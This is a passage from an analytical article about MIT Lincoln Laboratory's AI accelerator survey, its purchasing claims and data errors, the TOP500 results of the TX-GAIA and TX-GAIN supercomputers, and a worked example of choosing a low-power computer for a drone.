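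In the table, tensor arrays, which have a few large cores, get the same "high" rating for parallel performance as microcore meshes. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that more cores make a better accelerator, though a buyer who relied on the account might draw it.

### The claim about better purchases

Reuther says the surveys have helped many sponsors and government colleagues "make better research and acquisition decisions". He adds that the survey has been very valuable for deciding which GPUs the LLSC should consider for upcoming purchases.

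He is the only source for both statements. Sponsors bring their questions to his team, so he is well placed to know, but he is also describing the value of his own project. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does not name a sponsor, a program or a device that anyone bought or rejected because of the survey.

The documents show that the government wanted this information and received it. A Pentagon office supports the survey, and the laboratory's 2019 guide for government agencies included an early version of the plot. Officials have therefore probably used the survey to learn about the market. It is much harder to establish whether it led them to buy better hardware, because that requires working out what they would have bought without it.

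The claim about the LLSC is more modest, since it concerns which GPUs to consider rather than which to buy. Even so, the published survey cannot have led the center to consider Nvidia's H100 NVL, the GPU in its newest machine, TX-GAIN. The machine was running by June 2025, and the paper in which Reuther and colleagues describe the H100 NVL among that year's additions came out in October. The team may have used its data before publishing them, but a computing center would probably have considered Nvidia's latest GPUs anyway.

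For the next purchase, the survey's figures could mislead the center. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* gives these fp16 figures for two Nvidia GPUs:

| | Peak TOPS | Watts | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |

The B200's speed figure almost certainly applies only when the chip skips zeros in the weights, while the H100's does not depend on this. Without skipping zeros, the B200 reaches about 2,250 TOPS, which makes it 2.25 times as fast as the H100 and slightly less efficient. Comparing the two figures directly makes the B200 look 4.5 times as fast and 1.8 times as efficient.

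The center's own researchers recognize this problem. Byun, Luszczek and colleagues, including Reuther, write in *Easy Multi-Precision Acceleration via Vectorization* (2026) that counting skipped operations in a sense "gives credit for work that was not done". They also provide better evidence for a purchase than the survey does, because they ran programs on single computers with V100, H100 NVL and B200 GPUs. These included matrix multiplication, image blurring and beamforming, which combines signals from many sensors in radar and sonar.

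### An unbiased adviser

Reuther says the laboratory should be an "unbiased technical advisor". The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) such as Lincoln to act with objectivity and independence, to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsors. These centers can see government plans and confidential company data that ordinary contractors would not, and the government does not want them to profit from that access.

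The team's rules allow contact with vendors. According to IEEE HPEC, the survey paper shared a session at the September 2025 conference with an invited talk by Michael Förtsch, the head of Q.ANT, whose photonic processor the paper praises. Kepner and Reuther also chaired the keynote sessions, one of which featured a speaker from Nvidia. Such contact is normal for people who follow an industry, and the team limits vendors' influence by insisting on published figures, a rule that kept Q.ANT's processor off the plot.

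Unbiased advice can still be wrong. For example, *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* still lists the faulty 2019 speed for Intel's Arria FPGA in its 2025 data.

### TX-GAIA and TX-GAIN

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the LLSC's two most recent large AI machines, TX-GAIA and TX-GAIN. TX-GAIA, the "Green AI Accelerator", dates from 2019. In *New MIT Supercomputer Is Designed for AI*, Friedman listed weather forecasting, medical data analysis and the design of synthetic DNA among its planned uses. TX-GAIN, for "Generative AI Next", dates from 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says researchers use it to model how proteins interact, evaluate radar signatures and fill gaps in weather data.

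TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists a theoretical peak speed and a measured speed for each machine. The measured speed comes from Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The speeds below are in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second. The TX-GAIA figures are from TOP500's *TX-GAIA (Green AI Accelerator)*, and the running times follow from the number of equations and the measured speed.

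| | TX-GAIA | TX-GAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | about 880 V100s | 636 H100 NVLs |
| Peak, petaflops | 6.98 | 41.82 |
| Measured, petaflops | 5.16 | 13.39 |
| Measured share of peak | 74% | 32% |
| Equations solved | 4,455,360 | 2,860,032 |
| Running time | 3.2 hours | 19 minutes |

By peak speed, the new machine is six times as fast as the old one. On Linpack it is 2.6 times as fast.

TOP500 does not name the 2025 machine, but it is certainly TX-GAIN. Baskakova, Bergeron and colleagues (2026), in *TX-Digital Twin*, give TX-GAIN's rank in June 2025 as 114, the same as the unnamed machine's. They describe 318 nodes, or individual computers, each with two 24-core processors and two H100 NVL GPUs. An H100 has 132 cores, so the total is

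318 × (2 × 24 + 2 × 132) = 99,216

which is exactly the number of cores that TOP500 lists.

MIT News' *Lincoln Lab unveils the most powerful AI supercomputer at any US university* (2025) gives the machine's speed as two "AI exaflops", about 48 times the peak that TOP500 lists. That is about 3,100 TOPS for each of its 636 GPUs, three times the survey's fp16 figure for the same GPU. An H100 can reach that speed only in 8-bit arithmetic and only by skipping zeros, so the two exaflops don't measure how fast the machine will run 64-bit simulations, which are also part of its work.

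### Why TX-GAIN reached a third of its peak

The TOP500 listing does not explain the gap, but the figures suggest several likely causes, including the size of the test. Solving n equations with Linpack takes about ⅔ × n³ operations, while the table of coefficients has only n² numbers, so a larger problem involves more arithmetic for each number that the nodes exchange. TX-GAIA was slower and solved a larger problem, so its GPUs had hours of arithmetic to do. TX-GAIN's problem would have taken six minutes at its peak speed but took 19.

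The network probably slowed TX-GAIN too. Each TX-GAIN node has about eight times the peak performance of a TX-GAIA node, so it finishes its arithmetic sooner and spends more of its time waiting for data. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-gigabit link for each node, although TOP500 lists the network as 100-gigabit Ethernet.

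TX-GAIN's result may also improve with tuning, since the 32% of peak it reached comes from its first listing. TX-GAIA reached only 57% of its peak in its first listing, in June 2019. By November it had reached 74%, as its measured speed rose by 32% while its peak rose by less than 2%.

The GPUs themselves are unlikely to be the cause of the loss on Linpack. Byun and colleagues found that simple MATLAB and Python programs could get close to peak speed in matrix multiplication, including in 64-bit arithmetic. Those tests ran on single nodes, so the loss probably arises when hundreds of nodes work together.

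TX-GAIN may still train neural networks well despite the gap. Interrante-Grant and colleagues used it to train a language model on 202 million functions of compiled code. Training speed grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 128 nodes with 256 GPUs, and they concluded that the network was not a bottleneck. Their largest model had only 350 million weights, so a much bigger one might behave differently. Each GPU could also have been running far below its peak, since steady scaling shows only that adding nodes did not slow each GPU much.

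At first the GPUs in that project were often idle because data did not reach them fast enough. The researchers cut the dataset from almost 2 terabytes to 25 gigabytes by converting the code to tokens in advance. They then copied it to every node and loaded it with several processes at once. Without these steps, a faster GPU would have been idle for more of the time.

### Choosing a computer for a drone

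The survey is more useful at the start of a purchase, when the buyer has a power limit and a long list of products. Suppose a drone has 30 watts for a computer that must find vehicles in video. The camera records 30 frames per second, and the software cuts each frame into 16 tiles and runs a neural network on every tile. If the network needs as much arithmetic as VGG-16, or 31 billion operations per tile, the computer must sustain

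16 × 30 × 31 billion = 14.9 trillion operations per second

About 65 entries in the 2025 data in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* draw 30 watts or less, and 16 of those have a listed speed of at least 14.9 TOPS. The buyer can reject most of the others because a device can't exceed its peak speed. The Hailo-8 is still worth checking, because its listed 2.7 TOPS was measured on ResNet-50 and its peak is higher.

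Three of the 16 are chips that the 2025 paper dropped but the data page still lists. They include the fastest, from Cornami, and the third fastest, from AImotive. Another seven are bare chips or cards, which need other hardware that will also draw power. If the buyer wants a complete computer, six entries remain:

| System | Peak TOPS, int8 | Watts | Share of peak the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
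| Qualcomm QRB5165N | 200 | 30 | 7% |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | 50 | 25 | 30% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier | 32 | 30 | 47% |
| Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Toshiba | 20 | 10 | 74% |
| Qualcomm QRB5165 | 15 | 30 | 99% |

The team's 2021 utilization figures can narrow the list further. With each multiply-add counted as two operations, the Xavier NX reached 44% of its peak on ResNet-50 and the AGX Xavier reached 52%. The Xavier NX is therefore probably too slow for this job, and the AGX Xavier would have almost no margin. The Toshiba system and the slower Qualcomm one would need to reach an even larger share of their peaks than the Xavier NX would, so the best candidates are the QRB5165N and the Orin NX.

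The QRB5165N's figures need checking before anyone orders it. It has the same listed power as the QRB5165, 30 watts, but 13 times the speed. The team labels it "RB6", the name of a Qualcomm robotics kit that appears to pair the processor with a separate AI accelerator, so the 30 watts may not cover both.

The buyer should then borrow both computers and run the real network on recorded flight video. The test should count late frames, and also missed vehicles, because converting the network to int8 can make it less accurate. It should measure power where the battery connects, so the reading includes memory, storage and the camera link. A small computer may slow down as it heats up, so the test has to last as long as a flight, at the highest temperature the drone will meet. If the Orin NX keeps up with the video and the Qualcomm kit draws 40 watts, the buyer should choose the Orin NX, despite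 its much lower peak performance.
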